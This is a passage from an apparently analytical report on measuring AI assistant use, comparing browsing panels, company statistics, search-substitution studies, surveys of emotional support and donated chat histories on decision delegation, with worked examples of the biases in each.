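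Commercial interest probably influences the choices made before the counting more than the counting itself. A company can define attachment strictly or loosely, report messages or users, and decide whether to repeat a measurement that came out badly. Readers who see only the final percentage can't tell how much these choices affected it.

Both companies have released some of their classifier instructions, so other researchers can apply the same definitions to conversations that users donate. But those researchers can't rerun the analysis on the original sample, and no outside dataset covers the same users. The companies could make their totals much easier to judge, without releasing any conversations, by publishing each classifier's error rates and the number of ordinary conversations used to estimate them. They would also need to run the old and new versions side by side whenever they change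 the method.

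## Browsing panels and app-usage data

Market-research firms and academic teams can measure AI use without AI companies' help by paying people to let software record their browsing. Most of these records don't include what people write to a chatbot, but they show what else the same people do online before and after they start using one, which AI companies' logs can't. This makes them the best evidence of whether chatbots replace other everyday activities, at least those that take place on the web.

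### How panels record browsing

Panel members install software that logs the address of every page they open and when they open it. Most of this research uses the panel run by Comscore, an American firm that recruits households with incentives such as free software. The address of a Google results page usually contains the search terms, but an address on ChatGPT's site shows only that the person visited, not what they typed.

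Smaller panels can record more detail. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, paid people up to $245 to keep a browser extension for three months. The extension captured whole pages, including conversations with chatbots, and the analysis covers 308 participants. People who accept this much monitoring probably differ from those who refuse, and researchers can't weight a panel by willingness to be monitored as they can by age and income. Participants may also have private conversations with chatbots on another device.

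Data on phone use has a large gap. Much of the Comscore research covers only computers, so it misses use of the ChatGPT mobile app. App-store download counts fill little of this gap because they record installations, not use, and leave out preinstalled assistants.

In the UK, the Ipsos iris panel covers websites and apps on computers, phones and tablets. According to UKOM, which endorses the panel's figures, 21.7 million people aged 15 and over used an AI tool in December 2025, and 17.5 million used ChatGPT. The AI tool category leaves out AI built into Google Search or WhatsApp, as well as the Gemini and Copilot apps for iPhones, according to IAB UK's *AI Usage Statistics* (2026). The panel also leaves out children under 15, whom Ofcom, the UK regulator, covers separately in *Children’s Passive Online Measurement*.

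Work devices are missing from much of the American data. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* excludes computers labelled as work-owned, and Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* covers only personal devices that its 900 participants registered. A programmer who uses an assistant all day at the office could appear in either dataset as someone who never uses AI.

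### Why estimates of reach differ

Reach is the share of people who use something at least once in a given period. Estimates of AI's reach vary widely with the period, the devices and what counts as use.

| Group and date | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US households, October 2024 | Visited ChatGPT on a computer that month | 4.6% |
| US households, end of 2024 | Ever visited ChatGPT on a home computer | 16.3% |
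| US adults, March 2025 | Visited any AI tool's website that month on a registered device | 13% |
| US adults, August 2024 | Said they had ever used a chatbot | About 33% |
| UK internet users aged 15 and over, December 2025 | Used ChatGPT that month on a computer, phone or tablet | 33% |
| UK adults, November 2026 | Said they had used a chatbot in the past six months | 64% |

The first two figures come from Comscore's panel. The 4.6 per cent is from *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026), which counted each month's visitors. The 16.3 per cent is from *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, which keeps counting a household after its first visit, so its figure cannot fall. The last row is from an Ofcom survey reported in Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*.

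The household study compared its figures with surveys. In February 2024, 23 per cent of American adults told Pew that they had used ChatGPT, while the browsing data put the share of households at 9.3 per cent in late 2023 and 11.9 per cent by mid-2024. The researchers find the comparison reassuring because browsing on home computers should give a lower bound. The comparison does support the upward trend, but the panel is a poor guide to the level of use because its share was only about half the survey's, even though one user is enough for a whole household to count.

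Desktop data can miss a lot of Google use. Shi, Gu and Zhu found that, among households in their desktop data, ChatGPT's monthly reach rose from 4.6 per cent to a peak near 7.9 per cent between October 2024 and July 2025, while Google's stayed near 49 per cent. Half of these households are unlikely to have gone a typical month without Google, and many of them were probably searching on their phones.

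### Companies' headline user counts

AI companies usually announce how many people use a product each week or month. Gholami and colleagues cite roughly 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in mid-2025. Someone who asks one question counts the same as someone who asks a hundred. A monthly count will also be higher than a weekly one for the same product.

Adding up different companies' user counts also exaggerates the total, because many people use several assistants. The counts for the nine services that UKOM lists add up to 27.5 million for December 2025, but only 21.7 million people used any AI tool that month, so the sum is more than a quarter too high.

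OpenAI said in November 2026 that ChatGPT was handling a fifth as many searches as Google. As Shi, Gu and Zhu point out, this figure counts only requests that make ChatGPT search the web, and the news report they cite doesn't give the source of the Google figure. The comparison leaves out questions that ChatGPT answers without a web search, such as the meaning of a word, which people might once have typed into Google. It also includes requests that nobody would have googled, so it can't show how many Google searches ChatGPT has replaced.

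### What households did after trying ChatGPT

A household may start using ChatGPT because of another change, such as a lost job, that would have altered its browsing anyway. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* tries to avoid this problem by using browsing habits from before ChatGPT existed.

The researchers had a language model list five main activities for each website and judge which of them ChatGPT could help with. A household's "exposure" was the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites where at least four of the five qualified, such as Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet. More exposed households were more likely to try ChatGPT later. The researchers then compared browsing in 2022 and 2024 across 42,886 households and calculated:

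effect of adopting ChatGPT = effect of exposure on browsing / effect of exposure on adoption

The estimated effect of adopting ChatGPT on leisure browsing is about 0.029 / 0.019, or 1.5 on a logarithmic scale, so adoption multiplied leisure browsing by about 4.5. Time on productive sites, including ChatGPT itself, did not change noticeably. Search sites' share of browsing time fell by 17.7 percentage points and news sites' share by 3.9 points, while games' share rose by 9.9 points. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT made chores and study quicker and that households spent the time saved on leisure.

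The direction is plausible, but the size is very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for leisure runs from a rise of about a tenth to an eighteenfold increase. Dividing by 0.019 also magnifies any other influence about 50 times. If each unit of exposure would have raised leisure browsing by 1 per cent without ChatGPT, perhaps because students in these households had finished school, the calculation would produce a spurious ChatGPT effect of about 70 per cent. However, more and less exposed households did not diverge in the year before ChatGPT's release, and most of the change came in 2024, when use was growing fastest.

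In the study, during half-hour periods when people used ChatGPT, Google's share of browsing time was 16 percentage points higher than in matched periods for similar households that never used ChatGPT, and Wikipedia's share was unusually low. People can therefore use ChatGPT and Google together for a task even if they search less overall.

### Comparing early adopters with later ones

Most studies of whether AI replaces search compare households that have started using an assistant with households that will start later. In outline:

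effect = change in adopters' searches − change in searches among households yet to adopt

Suppose households that adopt an AI assistant in January go from 35 searches a week to 27 by June, while households that will adopt one in the autumn go from 35 to 32. The estimated effect of adoption is a fall of 5 searches a week rather than 8, because the other 3 would probably have disappeared anyway. Researchers often leave out households that never adopt, since their habits may be changing for other reasons.

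The estimate shows cause only if the two groups' searches would have risen and fallen together without the assistant, though they can start at different levels. Adopters also must not change their searching in anticipation of using the assistant.

The timing of adoption makes the first condition doubtful. A student who normally makes 30 searches a week might make 40 in the week they start an essay, then begin using ChatGPT the following week. Twenty weeks later, with the essay finished, the student would be back to 30. That is 25 per cent fewer searches than in the week before adoption, even though ChatGPT had no effect on them.

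Researchers check for this by looking at earlier weeks. Shi, Gu and Zhu found no clear divergence between the groups before adoption, but the test could miss a short burst of activity. A similar problem appears within a single day. *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics* (2026) notes that people turn to assistants during busy spells, such as planning a trip, when they would have kept searching anyway. Much of the apparent rise in searches after people used an assistant also appeared after placebo moments, when no event could have caused it.

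### Does AI replace web search?

The main estimates seem to conflict, but they follow people for different lengths of time.

| Group studied | Follow-up | Change in conventional searches |
|---|---|---|
| 2,041 adopters, December 2022 to December 2023 | Up to 47 weeks | More than 20% lower from about week 20 |
| 4,394 adopters, August 2023 to January 2024 | 12 weeks | A brief rise, then a decline with very uncertain estimates |
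| 1,008 adopters, October 2024 to July 2025 | Up to 30 weeks | A brief rise, then about 39% lower in weeks 20–30 |
| 945 existing ChatGPT users who gained its search feature in February 2025 | 25 weeks | No detectable overall change |

The first row comes from *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025). The drop was mainly in searches for information; people searched just as often for the name of a site they wanted to visit. They also visited education sites and the programming forum Stack Overflow less, but not Wikipedia or Reddit. Gholami and colleagues, in the second row, found that adopters visited more websites, and suggest that chatbots can add to search. But they stopped following people eight weeks before the decline that Padilla and colleagues report, and they do not make a firm causal claim.

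Shi, Gu and Zhu found both a rise and a later fall in searches among the same households. In the first four weeks after a household adopted an AI assistant, searches rose by about 9 a week. They then fell to 14 a week below the earlier average of 35, a drop of 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 13 to 65 per cent. The evidence for the later fall comes almost entirely from 366 households that adopted before 5 February 2025. *ChatGPT is eating informational search. Not commercial*, by McKaye, says an earlier version of the study reported a fall of 9.4 per cent, rising to 17 per cent after twenty weeks. Because the estimate more than doubled between versions, the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

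Their other test is less open to the problem of timing, because it uses a change whose date users didn't choose. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT's web search available to people without an account. The researchers compared 945 households that had been using ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Gemini but not ChatGPT. On average, the change in conventional searches was zero, give or take about 3.7 a week. This doesn't contradict the other results, because these households already had ChatGPT and gained only its web search.

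Households that had previously searched less than most did cut their searches, by 3.7 a week or 36 per cent. But they gained only about 0.11 ChatGPT sessions a week, or one every nine weeks. That is about 34 fewer searches for each extra session, too many for the extra sessions alone to explain. ChatGPT's web search may have made their existing sessions more useful, or they may have used ChatGPT more on their phones. Some of the estimated fall could also be due to chance.

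Studies of single sittings also disagree. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami and colleagues found that most chatbot use happened alongside search. But in *The New Shape of Search*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) found a search in only 46 per cent of sessions with an assistant, and no other web activity in 34 per cent. Both teams ended a session after 30 minutes of inactivity. The sessions in *Beyond Search* were often very long, with medians of almost two hours for those with a search but no chatbot, so a search was more likely to fall into the same session as a chat. Iannelli and Ai work for the company Scrunch AI and don't disclose their panel's size. They caution that a session with no further browsing doesn't prove that the assistant answered the question.

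The studies suggest that people search more while they are getting used to an assistant and less several months later. There is fairly good evidence that some searches disappear, but none of it establishes how many. The adoption estimates come only from the minority of people who used an assistant on a computer for at least three weeks in a row.

### Why search indices become harder to read

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) points out that people have to choose to open a chatbot, whereas Google puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the ordinary results by default. In Pew's data, 58 per cent of participants saw at least one AI summary in March 2025, more than four times the share who visited an AI tool's website.

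*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) ran 24,000 queries of its own across 243 countries to separate changes in Google's results from changes in what people search for. In the seven countries that already had AI answers in 2024, exposure to them rose by an average of 67 per cent in a year. By 2025, AI answered 65 per cent of general knowledge queries and 58 per cent of health queries worldwide, but only 13 per cent of shopping queries.

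AI search tools can reduce the number of searches by summarizing results or increase it by encouraging follow-up questions. The BBC's *AI challenges the dominance of Google search* reports Google's statement that its total number of queries is still growing, partly because of its AI tools. It also reports that an Apple executive testified that Google searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in more than 20 years. Both can be true, since Safari is only one way to reach Google.

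This is the instrument-change problem that affected Google Flu Trends, except that here the thing being measured causes some of the change. It can make an index based on shares of searches understate substitution. Suppose people make 1 million searches a week, 700,000 for information and 300,000 for the name of a website. If AI replaces a fifth of the information searches, 560,000 remain out of 860,000. Their share falls only from 70 to 65 per cent, so an index that started at 100 would drop to 93, although information searches fell by 20 per cent.

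Panels avoid this problem because they count each household's searches directly. But when a household searches less, panels can't show whether its members asked an assistant instead, searched on a phone, or skipped a follow-up search because an AI summary had already answered the question.

### What minutes and visits leave out

Browsing records can show that someone opens ChatGPT every evening and has stopped visiting a recipe site. That establishes a habit and probably a substitution, but not dependence, because the person might return to the recipe site without complaint. The records also can't show whether ChatGPT has replaced a cookbook or a phone call to a parent, because browsers record neither.

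Delegation is just as hard to detect in these data. Someone who looks at three hotels, opens ChatGPT and then books one of them may have asked it to choose, or only to translate a review. Fewer visits to Stack Overflow could mean that programmers get answers faster or that they can no longer fix their own code. Time spent is a weak indicator of distress, since a user may spend longer on homework than on asking for reassurance.

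Panels could measure dependence more directly during an outage. They would show who had been using the assistant just before it failed, including people who never post about it, and what those people did next. Going straight back to Google would suggest that the assistant was easy to replace, while opening a rival chatbot would suggest that the user needed an assistant but not that particular one. Shi, Gu and Zhu recorded 409,133 ChatGPT sessions in ten months, or about 170 in an average three-hour period. An outage of that length would give researchers enough cases to compare common responses, but too few to study rare ones.

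## Surveys and donated chat histories as checks on the traces

Surveys can reach people who are absent from most traces, including those who never post on a forum and those who don't use AI assistants at all. Researchers can also ask people directly whether they would miss an assistant, which is rarely clear from usage logs. Surveys are therefore the natural benchmark for search, forum and usage data, as long as different surveys agree and people describe their own habits correctly. Researchers can check these descriptions against chat histories that the same people donate.

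### What the main surveys found

The surveys appear to agree that about three in ten people turn to AI for support or company. The UK AI Security Institute found that 33 per cent of British adults had done so in the past year. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute report, puts the figure at 31 per cent. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina, gives 27 per cent. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports a Gallup poll in which 33 per cent of young people in 16 countries had used AI as a companion. An Israeli study, *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, found 29.3 per cent.

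One very large survey got a sharply different result. Dolan (2026) reports in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* that only 2.7 per cent of secondary school students in England used chatbots for that purpose.

| Survey | Date | Whom the percentage describes | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2025 | 2,028 UK adults | Emotional support or social interaction in the past year | 33% (8% weekly, 4% daily) |
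| Enock and Margetts | December 2025 | Weekly users among 2,002 UK adults | Personal and emotional support, at least occasionally | 31% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | May 2026 | 4,031 US adults who use the internet | Any of seven purposes in the past six months | 27% |
| Gallup | Published November 2026 | More than 16,000 people aged 15–22 in 16 countries | Use as a companion | 33% |
| *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* | Reported November 2026 | 584 Israeli adults who use generative AI | Emotional support or help with coping, at least once | 29.3% |
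| English school survey | Reported November 2026 | More than 24,000 secondary school students | Mental health support | 2.7% |

Much of the agreement is a coincidence, because the researchers asked different questions and calculated percentages of different groups.

### A percentage of whom?

In Enock and Margetts, the 31 per cent who sought personal support are a share of only those people who use a language model at least once a week. This group made up about 68 per cent of the sample, so weekly users who sought personal support were about 21 per cent of everyone surveyed.

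Even that is probably too high for the UK as a whole. Enock and Margetts recruited people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and matched the sample to the population by age, gender and region, but not by AI use. Of their sample, 92.7 per cent had used a language model. They cite a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC in which 58 per cent had used one and 35 per cent used one at least weekly. If 31 per cent of those weekly users sought personal support, they would make up 11 per cent of adults. The same survey answers could therefore yield a headline figure of 31, 21 or 11 per cent. The two lower figures leave out people who use AI for support but use it less than once a week.

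The Elon figure describes American adults who use the internet, whether or not they use AI. According to the methodology for *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), 1,000 of 4,031 people qualified as "AI companion users", which is 25 per cent, or 27 per cent after weighting. Most of the report's other percentages describe only these 1,000 people, so its finding that 31 per cent consider AI a friend amounts to about 8 per cent of online adults.

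News reports can obscure which group a percentage describes. The Israeli study covered only people who already used generative AI. Gawel's (2026) headline, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, includes the word "users", but it is easy to overlook. A poll by KFF, an American health research organisation, surveyed adults in general and found that 16 per cent had used AI for their mental health in the past year, according to WBUR's *many people now trust ai with their feelings*. The two results may be closer than they look. If half of all adults used generative AI, 29.3 per cent of users would be about 15 per cent of adults.

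The Israeli study also shows how much the result depends on who is in the sample. בליזובסקי (2026), in *בסקר ישראלי, 47% ממשתמשי הבינה המלאכותית שדיווחו על מצוקה קשה פנו אליה* ("In an Israeli survey, 47% of AI users who reported severe distress turned to it"), reports that people in severe distress were much more likely than the average user to seek support from AI. A survey that reaches too few of them will underestimate how many users seek support from AI, even if it has the right mix of ages and sexes.

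### How the question changes the answer

The Elon survey counted people as AI companion users if they had used AI for any of seven purposes, including "to amuse or entertain themselves". The next table converts the answers into approximate shares of all online adults.

| Answer | Share of AI companion users | Share of US adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 66% | 18% |
| Advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% |
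| Discussing feelings | 32% | 9% |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% |
| Company when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Role-play | 17% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |
| Would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot" | 24% | 6% |

People could choose several purposes, so these percentages don't show how many chose only entertainment. Excluding those people could lower the 27 per cent to as little as 10 per cent.

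The last row comes closest to measuring emotional reliance, because it is about losing the assistant. Another 40 per cent of AI companion users said they would miss it "a bit", and 36 per cent said they would not miss it at all. By this measure, more than a third of the people in the headline figure show no sign of emotional reliance.

Small changes in wording also produced different answers from the same people. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center gave them a list of purposes, 20 per cent ticked loneliness, but 38 per cent agreed that they sometimes chat with AI "just to feel less alone". On the same list, 32 per cent ticked discussing feelings, while 50 per cent agreed that they use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings. When Rainie and Husser asked whether AI was a friend, 31 per cent said yes, but only 17 per cent chose the comparison to a friend or confidante when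 offered three descriptions of the relationship.

Part of the difference may arise because people tend to agree with survey statements. The statements also set no time limit, while the list covered only six months. Either way, a change in wording between two surveys could look like a large rise in emotional reliance.

Survey estimates also depend on how often someone must use AI for support to be counted. Among the weekly users that Enock and Margetts studied, 12 per cent used AI for personal and emotional support "very often", 19 per cent "occasionally" and 24 per cent "very rarely". The published figure of 31 per cent leaves out the last group, and including it would give 55 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute counted anyone who had used AI in this way during the past year, however rarely, which may help explain its high figure. Only about a quarter of those people did so every week.

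Surveys of young people differ even more. According to Gault, 68 per cent of Gallup's respondents had asked AI for advice. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) reports that two in five young people in the UK had used an AI companion for emotional advice or therapeutic support. The 2.7 per cent from English schools is far lower, but it refers to "mental health support", which is a much narrower description. A 15-year-old who asks ChatGPT how to make up with a friend might call that advice but not mental health support. English secondary schools also include pupils younger than anyone in the other two surveys.

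People may also disagree about what an AI companion is. Autonomy found that four in five people aged 18 to 24 had interacted with one, while Enock and Margetts found that 20.2 per cent of UK adults had used one. In the United States, Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that 35 per cent of adults had tried a companion app. Yet only 8 per cent of Elon's AI companion users, or about 2 per cent of online adults, had used Character.AI, one of the best-known such apps, in the previous six months. Some people in the Verasight survey may have tried other apps or stopped long ago, and some may have counted ChatGPT as a companion app.

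The surveys don't necessarily contradict company logs, even though OpenAI classed only 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages as about relationships and personal reflection. If everyone sent the same number of messages, and a third of users sent one in 17 of theirs about such subjects while the rest sent none, these would make up about 2 per cent of all messages.

### Finding delegation in chat histories

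Surveys provide much less evidence about decision delegation. Enock and Margetts gave "asking for help with important decisions" as an example of personal and emotional support, so their 31 per cent figure combines delegation with emotional reliance. Among AI companion users in Elon's survey, 41 per cent had used AI to explore financial questions and 11 per cent to explore how to vote, but they may still have made those decisions alone.

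In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) looked for delegation in what people typed. They defined an "oracle" request as one that asks a language model for a judgement or decision on a subjective personal question. They divided such questions into four tasks, each with two possible roles for the AI, supplying the answer or helping the user find one.

| Task | The AI supplies the answer | The AI helps the user decide |
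|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: says what a friend's text means | Contextualizer: lists several things it could mean |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: says whether a manager was unfair | Deliberator: sets out what could make the criticism fair or unfair |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: picks a plan for the evening | Strategist: lists ways to spend the evening |
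| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer: writes a message to a friend | Editor: improves a message the user has written |

Decision-maker requests are the clearest cases of decision delegation. Ghost-writing is a less clear case, since someone who asks for a text cancelling dinner has already decided not to go. The researchers left out factual questions, fiction, technical writing and messages such as "I am feeling sad", which contain no explicit request.

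A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned each message to one of the eight roles or to "not applicable". To test it, two experts independently labelled 219 messages. Gemini's label matched one expert's for 72 per cent of the messages and the other's for 74 per cent. After allowing for chance, Gemini agreed with each expert about as well as they agreed with each other (0.67 and 0.71, compared with 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

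Gemini's labels were much less reliable for some roles. Of 30 messages it labelled as Interpreter requests, one expert agreed on 9 and the other on 14. Many of the rest still asked for some kind of verdict, but one expert thought 12 of the 30 were not oracle requests at all, and the other thought 9 were not. For Decision-maker, the experts agreed with 19 and 22 of Gemini's 30 labels.

To study private conversations, the researchers recruited 52 Americans through Prolific to download their ChatGPT or Claude histories. A website built for the study sent the messages to Gemini for labelling and showed each person charts of the results. Participants then gave the researchers a file of labels and dates without any text. This protected their privacy, but the researchers could not check the labels against the donated messages.

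The donated chat histories contained 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026, of which 30,645 were subjective personal questions. Requests for the AI to interpret or judge something greatly outnumbered requests for help thinking it through. Questions about what to do or say were more evenly divided.

People who ask for a decision don't necessarily follow it. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a real dilemma with a chat partner and report which way they were leaning before and after. Those who made at least one oracle request changed their position more than those who made none (1.16 points compared with 0.89). This suggests some link between asking for a verdict and being influenced, but people who were less certain to begin with might both ask for more verdicts and change their minds more.

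### What people got wrong about their own use

Before seeing their results, the 52 donors reported which of the eight roles they had used AI for and ranked them by frequency. Only 12 named their most frequent role correctly, somewhat better than the six or seven expected from random guessing.

The errors also had a pattern. Decision-maker ranked third in the self-reports but first in the logs, while deliberator fell from second in the self-reports to second to last in the logs. When an oracle role was among someone's three most frequent roles, that person ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 49 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for other roles. The researchers had asked about the previous six months, and limiting the logs to that period barely changed the results.

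Some of the mismatch probably comes from the questionnaire, which described the Deliberator role as "Help me get more information to make a judgment". That could include looking up reviews of a washing machine, a purely factual request that Gemini would have labelled "not applicable". Gemini may also have missed some real Deliberator requests. One expert found eight in the test sample, and Gemini labelled only three of them Deliberator. People may therefore remember their use more accurately than the Deliberator comparison suggests.

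This can't easily explain why people underestimated how often they asked AI to make decisions. The questionnaire described that role as "Decide what I should do", which is close to the definition Gemini used. Donors could also object after seeing examples from their own messages, but 51 of the 52 accepted the analysis as accurate in their written comments. Thirty-five expressed surprise, and one wrote, "I did not realize how much I guess I rely on the AI".

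Students' reports of using an assistant for companionship also did not match their chat records, and neither did the abstention participants' reports of cutting back. People may therefore misjudge how much they use an assistant and what they use it for.

Frequent delegation still doesn't establish dependence. Of the 52 donors, 25 thought they used AI about the right amount, 23 more than they wanted and 4 less. When asked for one change they would make, 19 said they intended to delegate less. Another donor said they asked AI to make decisions during stressful periods and went back to working things out alone when life calmed down. A survey or log from a single stressful month could make that person look much more dependent than usual.

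### Is delegation growing?

The donated histories give different answers depending on the denominator.

| Measure, within the same person | Change per year |
|---|---|
| All messages | 2.02 times as many |
| Oracle requests | 2.27 times as many |
| Odds that a personal question is an oracle request | Up 40% |
| Odds that any message is an oracle request | Up 9%, not statistically significant |

If half of a person's personal questions are oracle requests, which ask for a verdict, a 40 per cent rise in the odds would raise that share to 58 per cent a year later. But oracle requests can stay flat as a share of all messages if personal questions become a smaller part of what the person uses AI for. Suppose a person sends 1,000 messages in one year, including 250 personal questions, of which 125 are oracle requests. The next year, they send 2,000 messages, including 430 personal questions, of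 which 250 are oracle requests. Oracle requests have risen from 50 to 58 per cent of personal questions but are still 12.5 per cent of all messages.

Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the flat overall share to a fall in ghost-writing requests. When they left out writing and editing, the odds that a message was an oracle request rose by 30 per cent a year. This increase is relevant to decision delegation because ghost-writing is the least convincing form of it, but it appears only when writing and editing are excluded.

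The narrower evidence about decisions is mixed. Among personal questions, the odds of a Decision-maker request rose by 24 per cent a year, while the odds of an Interpreter request, the label the experts disputed most often, rose by 76 per cent. When the researchers analysed messages about work and relationships separately, they found no clear change in Decision-maker requests in either from September 2024 to August 2026.

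Comparing the earliest and latest periods directly would be misleading, because the earliest contained only 82 messages from three people, while the latest had 23,714 from all 52 donors. Oracle requests rose from 7.3 to 13.0 per cent of all messages between the two periods, but the 7.3 per cent represents only six messages.

The assistants also changed during these years, and their behaviour may affect what people ask for. Cheng and colleagues examined 95,405 messages from a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,015 people to a flattering, a challenging or a balanced chatbot. Oracle requests made up 5.4 per cent of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5 per cent to the challenging one and 4.4 per cent to the balanced one. A company could therefore change the rate of delegation in its logs by changing its model, even if its users' need for advice stayed the same. This would be a real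 change in behaviour, but it might not mean that people find it harder to decide without AI.

The trend is less clear in WildChat, an older public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The overall share of personal questions that were oracle requests did not change significantly between April 2023 and May 2024, but it rose when the researchers excluded writing and editing. Heavy users sent a disproportionate number of the messages in WildChat, so it can't show whether the trend among the 52 donors applies more widely.

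### Who gives researchers their chats

Cheng and colleagues began with 932 people, but only 139 met the requirements of regularly using ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and having had more than 50 conversations with an AI system. Of those 139, 52 (37 per cent) finished the study. The others may have disliked the idea of sharing their chats, or not come back after waiting a day or more for their data.

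The 87 people who qualified but didn't finish could have changed the main result substantially. The share of correct answers would have been 71 per cent instead of 23 if all of them had named their most frequent role correctly, and 9 per cent if none had. Neither extreme is likely, but ruling out much of the range between them requires assuming that the people who dropped out were similar to those who stayed.

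The criteria create another problem for trends, because they select people according to how they use AI now. Suppose 100 people each send 20 personal messages a month. A year later, half send 40 and the other half have stopped, so the average is still 20. A researcher who recruits only current users and looks back through their histories will find that use has doubled. Comparing each person with their own past doesn't solve this, because the people who stopped are missing from every month of the data. The bias most directly affects estimates of growth in messages, and it may have less effect on trends in the kinds of questions people ask.

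Researchers can partly correct for differences between donors and other users if they survey a larger group before asking for donations. They use the survey answers to estimate each person's chance of donating, then weight each donor by one divided by that chance. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users are lonely, and that everyone has the same number of conversations. If half of lonely users' conversations are emotional, compared with 10 per cent of other users', then 18 per cent of all conversations are emotional. Unweighted donations would tend to overstate that share if lonely users were more likely to donate.

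| | Users | Chance of donating | Donors | Weight | Emotional conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 200 | 10% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Not lonely | 800 | 30% | 240 | 3.33 | 10% |

The unweighted estimate from donors is 13 per cent, and weighting raises it to the correct 18 per cent. Weighting works only if lonely donors resemble lonely people who refuse to donate. If people with the most intimate conversations keep them private, the estimate will still be too low, and the error can't be detected from the donated chats.

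The choice of product can matter even more than the choice of donors. Signs of overreliance appeared in most of the conversations that Replika and Character.AI users donated, while Anthropic's classifier found dependency in well under 1 per cent of Claude conversations. The definitions also differ, but weighting could not make the users of a companion app represent people who mostly use AI for programming.

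Donated histories are therefore better for testing whether survey answers are accurate than for estimating how many people are dependent. For that test, researchers need survey answers and logs from the same people, but the group doesn't have to match the population perfectly. A bigger study would still need to check whether light users misjudge their habits as much as these frequent users did.

### When AI fills in the survey

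Another weakness of web surveys is that an AI assistant may write the answers. Someone can paste an open question into ChatGPT, or have an AI agent complete the whole questionnaire. People who depend on an assistant may be especially likely to do this, so the problem could be worse in surveys about AI dependence than in other surveys. Enock and Margetts recruited people on Prolific, as did Cheng and colleagues. Prolific participants are paid for each study they complete, so they have an incentive to finish quickly.

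A few such answers can seriously distort estimates of rare behaviour. If p is the true share of people who would answer "yes", a is the share of questionnaires that AI completes, and b is the share of those with a "yes", then:

observed share = (1 − a) × p + a × b

The next table shows what would happen if AI answered "yes" half the time when completing questionnaires. It uses the UK AI Security Institute's figures for past-year, weekly and daily use as the true values.

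| True share | Observed if AI completes 1% | Observed if AI completes 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33.2% | 33.9% |
| 8% | 8.4% | 10.1% |
| 4% | 4.5% | 6.3% |

AI-completed questionnaires would hardly change the estimate of how many people have ever used AI for support, but they could make the estimate of daily use more than 50 per cent too high. If their share grew from 1 to 5 per cent between two surveys, daily use would appear to rise by about 40 per cent without any change in behaviour. An agent that always denied using AI for support would lower the estimate instead.

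Survey companies often include questions with an instruction to choose a particular answer, to help catch people who aren't reading, but a capable AI agent can follow that instruction. Researchers could instead interview part of the sample by phone or in person and compare the results, although people may be less willing to tell an interviewer about an AI partner. Donated chat histories are another check, because they may show that a person pasted the questionnaire into ChatGPT.

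### Which forms of dependence surveys can check

Surveys are most useful as a benchmark for emotional reliance. People may hide it, but they usually know whether they feel attached to an assistant, and researchers can ask how they would feel if it disappeared. Logs offer some support for this, since people who told OpenAI's researchers that they considered ChatGPT a friend had more emotional conversations with it. To test whether forum posts or company figures follow the trend in emotional reliance, researchers would need to ask the same survey question repeatedly and report the answers as a share of all adults as well as of users. "Have you ever used AI for support?" would be a poor choice, because the share of people who have ever done so can keep rising while fewer do it each month.

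Survey answers are too inaccurate to serve as the benchmark for decision delegation. If a company's logs showed more delegation than a survey did, the error could easily be in the survey. Donated chat histories are a better benchmark for how often people ask AI to decide, but researchers would also have to follow up with donors soon after a sample of conversations to ask what they did with the advice.

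Measuring substitution in daily life takes more than one source. Browsing panels can count the web searches people stop making. People who don't remember how often they ask AI for decisions are unlikely to remember those searches accurately. But only surveys or diaries can show that AI has replaced a phone call or a cookbook. Of the 52 donors in Cheng and colleagues, 65 per cent said one reason they took personal questions to AI was that it was faster or easier than asking a person. This is some evidence of substitution, but it doesn't show how many of those questions they would otherwise have asked a person.

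Surveys also measure loss of ability poorly, because people may not know what they can still do without help. The frequent users in the Korean diary study underestimated how long their work would take without ChatGPT, and a questionnaire completed before the study would have recorded those wrong estimates.

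## Combining the sources into one estimate

Three prominent figures for emotional use of AI assistants are 33 per cent, 1.9 per cent and 0.15 per cent. The largest is more than 200 times the smallest, but they need not conflict because they measure different things. The UK AI Security Institute's 33 per cent is the share of British adults who used assistants this way over a year. The 1.9 per cent is a share of ChatGPT messages. The 0.15 per cent is OpenAI's estimate of the share of ChatGPT users who showed signs of a strictly defined, harmful kind of attachment in a single week.

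### How the three figures fit together

If everyone sends the same number of messages, and a third of users write about emotional matters in 6 per cent of theirs, those messages make up only 2 per cent of the total. But people who confide in an assistant may send more or fewer messages than other users. The next table shows what share of their messages would have to be emotional for such messages to make up 1.9 per cent of the total.

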